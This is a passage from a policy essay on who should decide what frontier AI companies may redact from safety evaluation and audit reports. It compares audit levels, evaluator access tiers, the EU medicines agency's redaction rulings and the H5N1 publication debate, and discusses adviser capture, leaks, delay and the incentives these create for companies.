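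Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which outsiders depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more private information and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The levels would help readers of a redacted report, who must now work out for themselves how closely an evaluator looked.

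Another paper from January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sorts the access a company gives its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can question the model and read its outputs but learns little about how the company built it. At the highest, the evaluator can examine and retrain the model and gets comprehensive information about it. Evaluators also need time, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

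Both schemes mostly determine what an expert may see. An evaluator with full access can still end up with a report the public can't read, as METR did in November 2026. The executive summary of *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that "auditors and companies" publish redacted versions and send full ones to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. It doesn't specify who decides if an auditor and a company disagree about a redaction.

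### Precedents from medicine and biology

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, has dealt with that disagreement for about a decade. A company that wants to sell a drug must give the agency its clinical trial reports. Under a policy adopted in 2014, the agency publishes these reports after deciding on the application. The company may propose redactions on commercial grounds but must justify each one, and the agency decides whether to accept it. The agency can refuse to redact a passage that is already public or contains nothing innovative.

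In the first year of publication, the agency accepted about a quarter of companies' proposed commercial redactions. Of some 1.3 million pages, about 0.01% contained a commercial redaction. The refusals suggest that companies ask for more secrecy than they can justify when they have to explain it to someone else. They don't prove bad faith, because a firm that could lose money through disclosure has reason to ask for more redactions than it needs.

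The agency's decisions have survived in court. PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, tried to stop the agency from releasing a trial report to someone who had requested it under the EU's access-to-documents law. PTC argued that such reports should be presumed confidential in full. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed PTC's appeal in January 2020. A company has to show how disclosing particular passages would harm it, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. xAI failed a similar test in California when it could not explain what was secret about its datasets.

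Drugs differ from AI models in two important ways. First, a drug maker usually has patents, and European law also stops rivals from relying on its trial data for several years, so a competitor who reads the report can't simply copy the product. An AI developer that published its training recipe would have much weaker protection. Second, the agency gets the reports because no company can sell a drug in the EU without approval, while most AI developers show outsiders their secrets voluntarily.

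American biologists have served as advisers with influence but no power to decide. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Officials would give those details to scientists with a good reason to see them.

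Nobody had a workable system for doing that, and a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, a board member, then complained that officials had chosen a one-sided set of speakers for the March meeting.

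Whether or not the board was right, outsiders could see what it advised, how far its members disagreed and what one dissenter thought of the process. The episode also suggests that a restricted group of readers may not be available when needed. If AI companies want to send hazardous test results to a few trusted people, they should probably set up the list and the secure channel before they have anything to send.

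### One figure under each arrangement

Suppose a developer's computing power for internal research grew 3.4-fold in a year, and the developer wants to keep that figure secret. The arrangements would differ greatly in how they handle the figure.

| Arrangement | Who would see the exact figure | Who would settle a dispute over publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's separate review | Reviewers, if the developer put it in a paper | Editors, who could only reject the paper |
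| Navaie's disclosure ladder | Depends on its level on the ladder | A set procedure if the figure is hazardous; less clear if it is only a commercial secret |
| Audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Auditors, the company's board and executives, perhaps a regulator | Unclear between auditor and company |
| Graded access for evaluators | Probably only evaluators at the highest level | Whoever the contract names |
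| Panel like CIRG | Members the developer chose to tell | The developer |
| Regulator like the medicines agency | The regulator, and everyone else unless the developer showed specific harm | The regulator, then a court |

Only the last arrangement would force the developer to explain itself to someone who could say no. Its explanation might be reasonable, since a rival who thought the developer had started the year with the equivalent of 100,000 chips could calculate that it now had 340,000, and might buy more in response.

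An adviser could then suggest publishing a range, such as "between threefold and fourfold". If computing power grows $g$-fold in a year, it doubles every

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g} \text{ months}.$$

The exact figure gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, and the range gives 6.0 to 7.6 months, so policymakers would lose almost nothing by getting only the range. With the range, the rival could only narrow the number of chips to between 300,000 and 400,000, but that would still be informative. The adviser would therefore need to find out whether rivals could already make a similar estimate from the developer's chip purchases and electricity use. If they could, the developer would lose nothing by publishing the range. Otherwise, it might be better to give the range to a regulator now and to the public a year later.

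### Expertise, authority and published advice

Answering questions like this takes people who know the industry's secrets, most of whom work or have worked for a developer. CIRG faced a similar problem because one of its members, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards that Anthropic's model attacked. He understands them as well as anyone, but he also has a personal stake in whether they last. A panel that excluded all such people would know too little, so a better rule is to publish members' interests and ensure that most members have no stake.

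The gpt-oss review suggests that advice can work without formal power, since OpenAI adopted recommendations it had no duty to follow. However, those recommendations took only some staff time and a few extra tests, and none required OpenAI to give up a commercial secret. In December 2026, Anthropic refused a request from the Commons committee that would have required it to give up something it valued. That refusal is a better guide to how companies respond to such requests.

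Advisers who can't overrule a company can still make it embarrassing for the company to refuse their advice, provided they can publish what they recommended. But advice on a secret may reveal the secret. A panel couldn't write that Anthropic should publish a particular bottleneck in its research without naming the bottleneck. It could, however, report the number of redactions it had reviewed. For example, it could say that of 20 redactions it had supported 14, asked the company to shorten four and opposed two, and that the company had restored the text of one of those two. METR's October terms already let METR say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. A count would add a simple measure that readers could compare between companies and from year to year.

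### Capture

Gyges's criticism of METR also applies to advisers on disclosure. If a company selects and pays them, and can drop them, they may learn to approve its redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't seek out a lenient auditor.

Drawing the advisers at random from a fixed list would help too. Suppose 5 of the 20 people on the list would always side with the company. A company that chose its own panel of three could fill it with those people, but a random draw would give them a majority only 14% of the time. A random draw offers no protection if most of the list is lenient, so the company must not control who gets onto it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, with standards that need government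 approval. That body could also keep the list of advisers.

### Leaks

The lattice papers show that this worry is justified. If each reader of a secret had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three readers and 19% with 21. The panel for each case should therefore be small, even if it is drawn from a long list.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues collect safeguards that other industries use when outsiders read sensitive documents. These include temporary accounts that expire automatically, access to only the information a reviewer needs, and document rooms on the company's premises. An adviser on redactions can work under stricter limits than an embedded evaluator because she doesn't need to run tests or explore internal systems. She needs the full document, the proposed cuts and someone to answer questions, all of which the company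 can provide in a locked room over an afternoon or two.

No rule would have stopped Hoskinson from posting a hash of a title he already knew. His leak revealed that the result existed and what it was about, but apparently not how to carry out the attack. Advisers will probably leak that something is happening more often than they leak technical details, and leaked details do far more damage.

### Delay

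PTC's dispute with the medicines agency lasted more than four years, from the agency's decision in November 2015 to the final judgment. A frontier developer's lead lasts months, so a company that could delay disclosure by going to court would protect its lead even if it eventually lost the case. The agency also suspended most publication under its policy in 2018 because of its workload, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It resumed only in 2023, with an exception for Covid-19 products in between.

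Advice doesn't have to take that long. CIRG's members had two weeks with the lattice results before the panel issued its statement. A developer could publish the undisputed material on the planned date and give the advisers perhaps 30 days to review the contested passages. If they missed the deadline, the company could redact those passages but would have to mark the redactions as unreviewed. When a delay would leave people exposed to an attack, the company should warn them first and argue about the details afterwards.

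### Discouraging companies from looking for risks

A company that must show its worst findings to outsiders might look less hard for them. In Ding's race model, developers that would otherwise have stayed silent submitted reports when they had a confidential channel. This supports letting advisers read a finding in private before anyone decides whether to publish it.

The incentive also depends on what the advisers see. One developer might run ten tests for dangerous abilities and find two, while another runs a single easy test and finds none. If the advisers receive only the dangerous findings, the careful developer looks worse. With a list of every test and the effort that went into it, they can see that the other developer hardly looked. CIRG asked for this kind of information when it told AI companies to share failed attacks as well as successful ones.

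A developer could still avoid trouble by running no tests at all, which would leave advisers with no results to review. The EU's rules address this by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them.
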